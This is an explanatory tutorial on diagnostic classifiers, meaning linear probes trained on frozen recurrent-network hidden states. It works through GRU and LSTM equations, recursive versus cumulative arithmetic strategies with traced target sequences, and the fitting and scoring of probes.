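# Diagnostic classifiers for testing hypotheses about what recurrent networks compute

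## Recurrent networks and the question of what they compute

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. In the mid-2010s such networks were a standard tool for machine translation, speech recognition and language modelling. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, but does not specify the procedure the network uses to produce them. A network that returns the right value for a long bracketed sum might keep a running total, or it might finish each bracket separately and combine the results later. Researchers can test such guesses with a diagnostic classifier, a small model, usually linear, that they train to predict a hypothesised variable, such as the running total, from the hidden states of an already trained network.

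### The update equations

All recurrent networks share one outer form, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write as

$$h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $t$ counts the symbols, $x_t$ is the vector for the $t$-th symbol, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous symbol, and $R$ is a function with learned weights. The network starts from an initial state $h_0$, often all zeros, and applies $R$ once per symbol, with the same weights each time. A second function, often a single linear layer, turns $h_t$ into an output, either after each symbol (to predict the next word, for instance) or only at the end.

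The simple recurrent network (SRN), which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, has the plainest version of $R$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ connects the input to the hidden state, the matrix $U$ connects the old hidden state to the new one, and the bias $b$ is a vector of constants. The function tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1.

SRNs do badly when an output depends on something far back in the sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons. First, the same vector has to produce the current output and preserve information for later ones. Second, backpropagation multiplies the training signal at every step back through the sequence, so the signal often shrinks to zero (the vanishing gradient problem). Later designs add gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that multiply another vector entry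 by entry. A value near 0 erases an entry, and a value near 1 lets it through.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, has two of them:

$$z_t = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r)$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U^h (h_{t-1} \circ r_t) + W^h x_t + b^h)$$

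$$h_t = z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ is multiplication entry by entry. Each line that has weights has its own $W$, $U$ and $b$. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes old state and candidate: where an entry of $z_t$ is 1 the old value survives untouched, and where it is 0 the candidate replaces it. (Some papers swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ in the last line, so a plot of update gates is unreadable until one has checked the equation.)

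The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries a second vector alongside the hidden state, the cell state $c_t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$

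$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the updated cell state passes to the hidden state. The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), Gers and colleagues added it in 2000.

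The three designs are closely related. Weiss and colleagues point out that a GRU with $z_t = 0$ and $r_t = 1$ is an SRN, and so is an LSTM with $f_t = 0$ and $i_t = o_t = 1$ if we drop the tanh in the last line of its equations. The entries of a GRU's state stay between −1 and 1, while an entry of an LSTM's cell state can keep growing as long as the network keeps adding to it. This difference will matter later, for networks that have to count.

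### Everything about the past is in the state

After a network has read $t$ symbols, every later output depends only on $h_t$ and the symbols still to come, because the equations contain no other route from the early symbols to the late outputs. In an LSTM, $h_t$ and $c_t$ together play this role, and in a network with several recurrent layers, the states of all the layers do. If two different openings lead to the same state, the network will therefore respond identically to every continuation. So if the network gives different answers after two openings and the same continuation, its states after those openings must have differed.

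*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) includes two expressions that differ only in their third symbol: (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), which equals 12, and (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)), which equals 4. A network that reads brackets, numbers and operators one by one then receives the same ten symbols in both cases. If it gets both answers right, its state has retained some information about the plus or minus through all ten updates.

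Ordinary sentences require the same thing. In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "were" agrees with the plural noun "flights" five words back, with the singular noun "airline" in between.

Recurrent networks are unusual in that, without attention, a single vector has to hold everything about the sentence. In a translation network without attention, the part that writes the translation receives only the source sentence's final state, which Jurafsky and Martin call a bottleneck. With attention, it has access to a weighted average of all the states from the source sentence.

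However, this argument establishes only that the state contains whatever the later answers depend on, not what form that information takes. Halfway through a sum, the state could hold a running total, or it could hold a scrambled record of the symbols so far that the network sorts out later. The form is more constrained at the end. The arithmetic networks of Hupkes and colleagues produce their answer through a single linear layer, so after the last symbol, an accurate network's state must contain the answer in a form that a linear layer can read. Experiments are needed to determine what the state holds earlier in the sequence.

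### Plotting single cells

The most obvious way to study what a recurrent network computes is to look at its internal values. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured each character in a passage by the value of one cell (one entry of the LSTM's cell state) at that point. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started each line at a high value and decayed with each character until the line break, so it worked as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply. One quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such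 cells form on short patterns first and then generalise to longer ones.

They also measured how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. A few forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes their cells nearly perfect accumulators. *LSTMVis* (2016) turned this kind of inspection into an interactive tool and first demonstrated it on a toy language of brackets nested at most four deep. The plotted states changed mostly at brackets, as they should if the network tracks nesting.

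Hupkes and colleagues tried the same thing on a network small enough to inspect every unit, a GRU with 15 hidden units. It was the best of 20 they had trained to compute the value of bracketed sums and differences. They plotted all 15 activations while the network processed three expressions, and labelled each symbol with whether one hypothesised procedure would be in adding or subtracting mode at that point.

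Cells 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode switched from adding to subtracting. Cell 10 could have been marking the stretch of the expression that a minus sign governs. The last cell responded to minus signs, but apparently did other things too. The output weights made these patterns harder to interpret, because cell 1 had a negative influence on the predicted answer while cell 12 had hardly any. Cell 12 might still affect the answer indirectly, through other cells at later steps, but a plot of activations cannot show whether it does. The gate statistics were also largely inconclusive. Some update gates preserved old values much of the time, and several reset gates were often shut. Hupkes and colleagues treat these observations as pointers and do not conclude from them that the network computes the mode.

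I would put most of the blame on the method here rather than on the network.

 

### Why a plot can miss a variable

Plotting one cell reveals a variable only if that cell carries it more or less alone, and nothing in training favours such an arrangement. Suppose a variable $v$ is always 0.1 or −0.1, and an unrelated quantity $u$ is always 0.8 or −0.8. Let one cell hold $v + u$ and another $v - u$. Each cell's plot then mostly shows $u$, and the correlation of either cell with $v$ is only about 0.12. Yet half the sum of the two cells is exactly $v$ at every step, which a person looking at the plots one at a time will miss. A later layer of the network can easily recover $v$ from the two cells because its weight matrices compute weighted sums.

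The example also shows the converse difficulty, in which one cell carries two things at once and so looks like neither. One might still try combinations of 15 cells by hand, but the largest networks of Karpathy and colleagues had 512 cells in each of up to three layers. Hupkes and colleagues compare inspecting cells this way to searching for a needle in a haystack. Even a cell with a clear interpretation supports only a qualitative claim, based on the few passages someone has inspected.

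### The diagnostic classifier

Their alternative starts from the variable instead of the cell. The researcher first works out which value the variable should take after each symbol of a sentence; these values are the target sequence. For a simple variable such as "number of symbols so far", the target sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researcher then runs the trained network on many sentences, records its hidden states, and fits a small model that predicts the target $v_t$ from the state $h_t$. In the linear case the prediction is

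$$\hat{v}_t = w \cdot h_t + a$$

where the vector $w$ has one weight per hidden unit and $a$ is a constant. The same $w$ and $a$ apply at every step and in every sentence. The network itself is frozen, so fitting the classifier changes nothing inside it. The result is a number, the decoding accuracy, which measures how well the classifier predicts its target on sentences it was not fitted to. In the two-cell example above, the fit would put a weight of one half on each cell and recover $v$ perfectly.

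Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, deliberately use a linear model so that the classifier reads out what is already in the network's state rather than carrying out complex computations of its own. A powerful classifier could take a state that merely stored the input symbols and do the arithmetic itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

That workshop paper, from December 2016, introduced the name and the method, and the same three researchers published the longer journal article in 2018. Two other groups also developed similar techniques in 2016. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers on the single vector that a network produces for a whole sentence. Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, used logistic regression to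 predict word boundaries from the hidden states at every time step of a network trained to match transcribed speech to pictures. The broader family is now usually called probing classifiers, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as classifiers that predict some linguistic property from a model's representations.

### Presence of a property and choice of algorithm

Most work in that family tests whether a property is present. Adi and colleagues, for example, tested whether a sentence vector reveals the sentence's length, the words in it and their order. They divided lengths into eight bins, and when the LSTM vectors had enough dimensions, a classifier predicted the correct bin in 82 to 87 per cent of cases. Always guessing the most common bin would be correct in 20 per cent. They start from the cautious premise that if they cannot train a classifier to predict a property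 from the vector, then the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way.

Success is harder to interpret, as one of their own results shows. They also tested plain averages of word vectors, which are the same whatever order the words are in. A classifier given such an average and two words from the sentence could still tell which word came first in 70 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. They suggest this is because some English words tend to precede others. So a classifier can partly recover word order from a representation that was built without using it.

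Hupkes and colleagues call this first use of the method feature testing. They also propose a more ambitious use, the subject here, which is to find out which of several algorithms a network is running. They place this question at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps and intermediate results by which a system solves a problem. This level is distinct from the problem itself and from the physical parts that carry out the steps.

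For this second use, the researcher has to compare scores for at least two candidate procedures. Each must be specified closely enough to yield a value after every symbol, and the values must differ at some step. For arithmetic, the candidates were a recursive strategy, which finishes each bracketed part before combining it with the rest, and a cumulative strategy, which adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. Both reach the same correct answer, so a correct final output cannot distinguish them, but partway through an expression they often require different numbers in the hidden state.

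## Writing a hypothesis as a value for every time step

To turn a hypothesis such as "the network solves the inner bracket first" into a target sequence, the researcher writes it as a program, runs the program on every test expression, and records the values the program stores at each step.

### The arithmetic language

Hupkes and colleagues did this for an artificial language that Sara Veldhoen had introduced in a 2015 master's thesis. It has 25 words: the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. An expression is either a single number or a string of the form ( A plus B ) or ( A minus B ), where A and B are expressions. For example, (10 − (5 + 3)) is an expression with the value 2, but 10 − 5 − 3 is not an expression because it has no brackets. A negative number such as −3 is one word, so its sign does not count as an operator.

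L$k$ is the set of all expressions with $k$ numbers. Each expression in it has $k-1$ operators and $k-1$ pairs of brackets, so it has $4k-3$ symbols in total. The network reads one symbol per time step, so an L9 expression takes 33 steps.

Hupkes and colleagues chose arithmetic because it isolates nesting from the ambiguity, idioms and irregular forms of natural language. Subtraction matters because with addition alone, the brackets would never change an answer and a network could ignore them.

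### Two programs

Both programs below use a function apply(mode, a, b), which returns a + b if the mode is plus and a − b if it is minus. They also use stacks, which are lists where a program adds ("pushes") and removes ("pops") items only at the end. The recursive strategy needs two of them:

```
result = 0, mode = +
result_stack = [], mode_stack = []
for each symbol:
    "("      push mode onto mode_stack
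             push result onto result_stack
             result = 0, mode = +
    ")"      mode = pop mode_stack
             previous = pop result_stack
             result = apply(mode, previous, result)
    "+"      mode = +
    "-"      mode = -
    number   result = apply(mode, result, number)
return result
```

The cumulative strategy needs one:

```
result = 0, mode = +
mode_stack = []
for each symbol:
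    "("      push mode onto mode_stack
    ")"      mode = pop mode_stack
    "+"      do nothing
    "-"      flip mode
    number   result = apply(mode, result, number)
return result
```

In the second program, a minus flips the mode between addition and subtraction instead of always setting it to subtraction. This is because a minus inside a subtracted bracket means addition, so 5 − (2 − 3) is 5 − 2 + 3. The closing bracket restores the mode that held when the bracket opened. This works only because every operator has its own brackets. In 10 − 5 − 3, which has no brackets, the second minus would flip the mode back to addition and the program would return 8 instead of 2.

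The two programs have to remember different things:

| | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current result | value so far of the innermost open bracket | signed total of all numbers so far |
| Current mode | latest operator in that bracket | whether the next number raises or lowers the total |
| Stored numbers | one unfinished result per open bracket | none |
| Stored signs | one operator per open bracket | one mode per open bracket |

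Both strategies need to store signs, as the expressions beginning (8 − … and (8 + … in the previous section show, but only the recursive strategy also needs to store numbers. A recursive network with a fixed number of hidden units would have to keep more numbers separate as brackets open, whereas a cumulative network holds one number at any depth. Hupkes and colleagues therefore expect the strategies to differ in their sensitivity to noise and in which structures are hard for them when memory is limited.

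### One expression, symbol by symbol

The table shows the values that both programs compute for ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ). *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (Hupkes, 2020) also works through this example. Each row gives the values after the program processes that row's symbol. In the recursive stack, "5 −" means a stored result of 5 with a stored minus, and the newest item is on the right.

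| Step | Symbol | Recursive result | Recursive mode | Recursive stacks | Cumulative result | Cumulative mode | Cumulative stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | 0 + | 0 | + | + |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | 0 + | 5 | + | + |
| 3 | − | 5 | − | 0 + | 5 | − | + |
| 4 | ( | 0 | + | 0 +, 5 − | 5 | − | +, − |
| 5 | ( | 0 | + | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | + | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | − | +, −, − |
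| 7 | − | 2 | − | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | − | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| 9 | ) | −1 | + | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 10 | + | −1 | + | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | + | 0 +, 5 − | −1 | − | +, − |
| 12 | ) | −1 | − | 0 + | −1 | − | + |
| 13 | ) | −1 | + | empty | −1 | + | empty |

After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of (2 − 3), and the 5 is on the stack. The cumulative result is 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3. The results differ after eight of the thirteen symbols and agree again from step 12, when the bracket that followed the first minus closes. Each column of results is a target sequence for a regressor, and the column of cumulative modes is a target sequence for a two-way classifier.

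Such targets are easy to get wrong. The recursive pseudocode that Veldhoen and colleagues printed in 2016 lacks the line that resets the mode to plus at an opening bracket. If followed literally on (5 − (2 + 3)), it subtracts the 2 inside the inner bracket and returns 4 instead of 0. The journal article includes the reset and reports the same correlations between predicted and target values, so the error was probably only in the printed pseudocode. Running the program on many expressions and comparing its final values with the known answers would catch this kind of error.

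Timing errors are harder to catch because they don't change the final value. In one example in Hupkes's thesis, the running total drops from 2 to 1 at an opening bracket, one symbol before the number 1 that causes the drop. A classifier fitted to that sequence would have to predict a total that depends on a number the network had not yet read. A target that changes immediately would also fit badly if the network took an extra symbol or two to finish each addition, even if the hypothesis was right about the order of operations.

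### Where the two results coincide

There is a simple relation between the two columns of results. Write $R_t$ for the recursive result after symbol $t$ and $C_t$ for the cumulative one. Suppose $d$ brackets are open, with stored results $s_1, \dots, s_d$ and stored operators $m_1, \dots, m_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then

$$C_t = s_1 + m_1\bigl(s_2 + m_2(\cdots(s_d + m_d R_t)\cdots)\bigr)$$

At step 8 of the trace, this gives 0 + (5 − (0 + (−1))) = 6. The cumulative result is the answer the recursive program would return if every open bracket were closed at that point. This relation holds at the start, and every symbol preserves it. An opening bracket stores the old result and restarts from 0, which leaves the right-hand side unchanged. A closing bracket only carries out the innermost step of the formula. A new number changes both sides by the same amount.

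When a bracket opens at the start of an expression or directly after another opening bracket, the program stores 0 and plus, and that bracket has no effect in the formula. The program can store something else only when a bracket opens after an operator, so the two results can differ only while such a bracket is open.

In a fully left-branching expression, all the brackets open at the start, so the results coincide at every symbol. The modes coincide as well, because every stored mode is plus. The recursive program has an extra stack, but it contains nothing except zeros. No measurement on such expressions can separate the two strategies, however accurate the classifier. A fully right-branching expression opens every bracket after the first directly behind an operator. Here is one short example of each, with the same numbers and operators in the same order:

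| Step | Left-branching | Recursive | Cumulative | Right-branching | Recursive | Cumulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ( | 0 | 0 | ( | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ( | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | − | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | − | 6 | 6 | ( | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | ) | 4 | 4 | − | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | − | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | ) | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | ) | 1 | 1 | ) | 7 | 7 |

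Longer right-branching expressions follow the same pattern. In (8 − (3 − (2 + 4))), the recursive result after each number is 8, 3, 2 and 6, and the cumulative result is 8, 5, 7 and 11. Each opening bracket resets the recursive result to 0, so the result equals the number just read, except after the last number, which is combined with the one before it.

Right-branching expressions are therefore less useful for testing the recursive hypothesis. If a network only stored the latest number, a classifier for the recursive result would still do well on most of the symbols before the brackets close, even though the network had computed nothing. Expressions that mix left and right branching are a better test. In the traced example, the recursive result after the 7 is 6, which is neither the latest number nor the running total.

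### Choosing inputs on which the hypotheses disagree

The two strategies will give different results at many steps in a random sample of long expressions. Nine numbers, for example, can be bracketed in 1,430 ways, and only one of these is fully left-branching. But the strategies never differ on expressions with one or two numbers, and even in long expressions their results are equal at many symbols. An average over all symbols mixes these steps with the informative ones, so it makes sense to compute a separate score for the steps where the targets differ.

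The size of the difference also matters. After the 2 in the traced expression, the two results are 2 and 3, and a regressor with a typical error of one or two could not distinguish them. After the 3, they differ by seven. Some expressions have the right shape but still don't distinguish the two hypotheses. In (0 + (4 − 1)), for example, the stored result is 0 and the stored operator is plus, so the results agree throughout.

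Additions are a less obvious trap. If no minus precedes an opening bracket, every $m_j$ is $+1$ and the formula reduces to

$$C_t = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_d + R_t$$

If no brackets are subtracted, a network could use the recursive strategy and store each unfinished result in its own part of the hidden state, and a linear classifier could still score highly on the cumulative result by adding those parts. When some brackets are subtracted, the sign of each stored result depends on the operators before it, so no fixed set of weights on the stored values gives the total. The test set should therefore contain many subtracted brackets, preferably nested ones.

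Neuroscientists have the same problem when two models of a sensory neuron are both plausible. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* recommends fitting the rival models during the experiment and using them to generate "critical stimuli" that best discriminate between them. Neuroscientists have to do this while the neuron is still under observation, but a researcher studying a trained network can make another test set after discovering that the first was uninformative.

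*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests language models on twin sets of problems that differ only in the operation, so that one set requires $a + b$ and the other $a - b$. If a model's state contained just a generic mixture of the two inputs, both values might be readable in both sets. If the model computes the value it needs, the sum should stand out in the plus problems and the difference in the minus problems. Merin uses this design because inputs leave widespread traces in the model's state, so a classifier for a "computed" value may only be detecting the numbers that went into it. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a detectable trace at the last symbol of the prompt.

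### Variables that only one hypothesis needs

Each program has to store more than the result. Hupkes and colleagues also trained classifiers on the cumulative mode, which they say in the short version of their article plays no role in the recursive strategy. That needs some qualification, because the recursive program also has a mode, the latest operator in the current bracket. The two modes differ exactly when an odd number of the open brackets follow a minus. In the traced expression, they differ from step 4 to step 11. In a right-branching expression with only plus signs, the modes agree at every symbol even though the results differ. The mode, like the result, therefore distinguishes the two programs only on some expressions.

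Only the recursive strategy, however, has to store unfinished results. In ((5 − 1) − (2 − 3)), the recursive program still holds a 4 after reading the final 3, because it hasn't yet subtracted the second bracket from it. By then the cumulative program's total has gone from 4 to 2 to 5, and the program doesn't use the 4 again. The stored 4 is a better target than the stored 5 in the traced example, because the 5 is an input word, which a network might retain for other reasons.

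*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looks for an intermediate value of this sort in a language model. Given "2 + 3 * 3 =", a model that multiplies first has to compute 9, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 11. The study trains a linear probe at each layer to predict these intermediate products.

Extra variables are needed to distinguish two hypotheses that give the same results throughout. Hupkes describes two ways of keeping the cumulative mode. A network could store the mode at every opening bracket, as in the pseudocode, or use its stack only for brackets that follow a minus. Both versions produce the same totals and modes for every expression. But the second must track whether the current symbol is within the scope of a minus, and how many brackets must close before that scope ends (two, after the 3 in the traced expression).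 Each of these two quantities gives another target sequence.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, apply the same reasoning to transformers, the layered networks behind current language models. Their models had to work out the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. For each candidate algorithm, Li and colleagues wrote down the value it would store at each layer and position, and derived what a linear probe should find. If a model combines the rearrangements one by one, a probe at layer $l$ should recover the current order at $l$ of the $T$ positions. If it merges neighbouring groups of rearrangements, the number of positions doubles with each layer, to $2^l$. With 16 rearrangements, a probe at the third layer should recover the order at 3 positions under the first algorithm and 8 under the second.

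Another candidate, which Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, predicts the same doubling. But it first works out, within a fixed number of layers, whether the order results from an even or an odd number of swaps. So they trained a second probe for this parity. Their models used either plain merging or the parity version, and the first probe alone could not have distinguished the two.

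### What would count against each hypothesis

Veldhoen and colleagues found in 2016 that classifiers for the cumulative values did worse on right-branching than on left-branching expressions. They called this consistent with the cumulative strategy, reasoning that information on a larger stack is harder to use. In their 2018 journal article, the three researchers called the same pattern inconsistent with the strategy, because the program needs its stack for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones.

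The pseudocode only partly supports the second reading. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number, so the modes the program pops can't affect the total. In a left-branching expression, the program pops a mode before every number from the third onwards. But that mode is always plus, so a network could handle these expressions without a stack by returning to plus at each closing bracket. The program specifies which values a network should hold, but predicting its mistakes requires a further assumption about which operations it performs poorly. If that assumption is made after seeing the scores, the prediction is a much weaker test.

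Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and should develop clear, falsifiable hypotheses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call for clear criteria of success or failure and find that many current accounts of networks' mechanisms still fall short.

Merin's study gives an example of such criteria. It measures how far the readable value follows the operation, as a fraction of how readable the required value is. The verdict is "follows" if this fraction is at least 0.30 and some further conditions hold, "does not follow" if the upper bound of the estimate is below 0.10, and "unclear" otherwise. Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 simulated sets of states that mixed the inputs without containing the candidate value. The highest fraction among them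 was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up. An earlier version of the test, based on classifier accuracy, failed a control on a value the model certainly computed. Even random functions of the two inputs were almost perfectly readable at that point in the model, so accuracy could not be much higher for the correct function.

Researchers could write down the criteria for the arithmetic networks before fitting any classifier. On the symbols where the cumulative and recursive results differ, a clearly lower error for one result would count against the strategy that computes the other (the trained GRU's scores favoured the cumulative strategy). Failure to decode the cumulative mode inside subtracted brackets would also count against the cumulative strategy, even if the totals were decoded accurately, because the program needs the mode to produce those totals. *An Inner Interpretability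 Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) adds that the predictions should at least differ from those for an untrained network, and that researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism would predict the same thing. If the cumulative result could be decoded just as well from a network with random weights, a good score for it would be no evidence that training had produced the strategy.

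## Collecting states and training the classifier

Once every sentence has a target sequence, the rest is ordinary supervised learning, with the network's states as inputs and the target values as labels. The steps are:

1. Freeze the trained network's weights.
2. Run the network on a corpus and store its state after every symbol.
3. Pair each state with the target value for the same step.
4. Divide the corpus, by whole sentences, into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
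5. Fit the classifier on the training set, and use the validation set to choose any settings.
6. Test the classifier on the test set, and then on sentences of lengths that the training set lacked.

### Storing the states

The weights stay frozen because the fit could otherwise push the target variable into the states.

The 15-unit arithmetic network produces 33 vectors of 15 numbers for an expression with nine numbers. Language models produce far more. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and stored five vectors per layer at each word: the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates. For 1,000 sentences of 12 words each, that would be 78 million numbers, or about 300 megabytes. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) describes a software library that writes such vectors to disk while the network runs and later loads only the sentences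 or words of interest. The network has to run only once, so testing another hypothesis only requires fitting another classifier.

Jumelet notes that LSTM language models do better when they start from the state left by a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker than when they start from zeros. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, started their model from the average of its final states over the whole corpus.

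### The two formulas and their losses

Number all the stored states in the training set from 1 to $N$, whatever sentence they come from, and write $h_n$ for a state and $v_n$ for its target. For the linear regressor, with its weight vector $w$ and constant $a$, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

$$L(w, a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (v_n - w \cdot h_n - a)^2$$

Solving a set of linear equations gives the exact minimum of this loss. At the minimum, the errors add up to zero, and they still do if each error is multiplied by the corresponding value of any one hidden unit.

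For a yes-or-no target $y_n$, such as whether the mode is subtraction, a logistic classifier turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

$$p_n = \sigma(w \cdot h_n + a)$$

$$L(w, a) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[ y_n \log p_n + (1 - y_n) \log (1 - p_n) \bigr]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label adds about 0.01 to the sum, and the same probability on the wrong label adds 4.6. With more than two labels, each label $k$ gets its own weights, and its probability is $\exp(w_k \cdot h_n + a_k)$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all labels. The loss is then the average negative log probability of the correct label.

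With hundreds of units, the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training set, so researchers often add a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$, shrinks all the weights, while an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, sets many of them to exactly zero. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, used an L1 penalty and found that a few components were enough to predict accurately whether a word was inside a given type of phrase.

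In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) warn that correlations among units can make the classifier's weights a misleading guide to which units matter, because the fit can divide the weight between two similar units in many ways.

### A worked example

This example uses a network with two hidden units, and the target is the number of symbols read so far. The states below are made up. Minimising the squared error on only the four states of the first sequence gives $w = (4, -1)$ and $a = 1$.

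| Sequence | Step | State | Target | Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Training | 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Training | 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Training | 4 | (0.7, −0.1) | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| New | 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| New | 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| New | 3 | (0.5, 0.3) | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
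| New | 4 | (0.8, 0.2) | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| New | 5 | (0.9, 0.2) | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| New | 6 | (0.9, 0.1) | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

For the first row, the prediction is 4 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.1. The four training errors add up to zero, as they should at the minimum, and their mean square is 0.025. Three fitted numbers can follow four data points closely whether or not the network counts, so only the error on the new sequence is informative. Its mean square over the first four steps is 0.115, which is still far below the 1.25 from always predicting the average target, 2.5.

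The mean squared error jumps to about 1.3 at steps 5 and 6, which are beyond the lengths in the training set. This classifier can never predict more than 6, because the units of an SRN or GRU stay between −1 and 1, so the largest possible value is 4 + 1 + 1. A test on sequences of up to four symbols would not have revealed this limit.

### Squared error, correlation or accuracy

The mean squared error depends on the scale of the target. Running totals spread out as expressions get longer, so an error of 4 may be poor for expressions with three numbers and good for those with nine. Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ doesn't depend on scale, which makes it easier to compare lengths or hypotheses. But it also ignores constant offsets, so predictions of 11, 12, 13 and 14 for targets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 1. Another option is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared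 error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. It has no units either, but it does penalise offsets. On the first four steps of the new sequence above, $r$ is 0.97 and $R^2$ is 0.91.

Hupkes and colleagues used correlation for the cumulative and recursive results, and accuracy for the mode. Accuracy is the share of labels predicted correctly, and it has to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

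Accuracy can be very misleading when a label is rare. In *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation in task-oriented dialogue*, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018) used a classifier to look for words that a speaker takes back, such as "six" in "for six, I mean, for eight". The classifier found 89.4 per cent of these words (its recall), but only 15.0 per cent of the words it flagged had actually been taken back (its precision). If one word in a hundred were of this kind, the classifier's accuracy would be about 95 per cent, but a classifier that always answered "no" would reach 99 per cent.

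A related measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, no matter how rare positives are.

Scores per word can also hide how the errors are distributed. Jumelet and Hupkes trained a classifier to mark which words lie within the scope of a negation. It labelled 89.7 per cent of words correctly, but in a sample of 3,000 sentences it got only 56.8 per cent completely right. With almost 16 words per sentence, fewer than one sentence in five would have been completely right if the errors were independent, so they must have clustered. Jumelet and Hupkes report that many errors came from longer sentences in which the classifier mislabelled much of the stretch after the scope ended.

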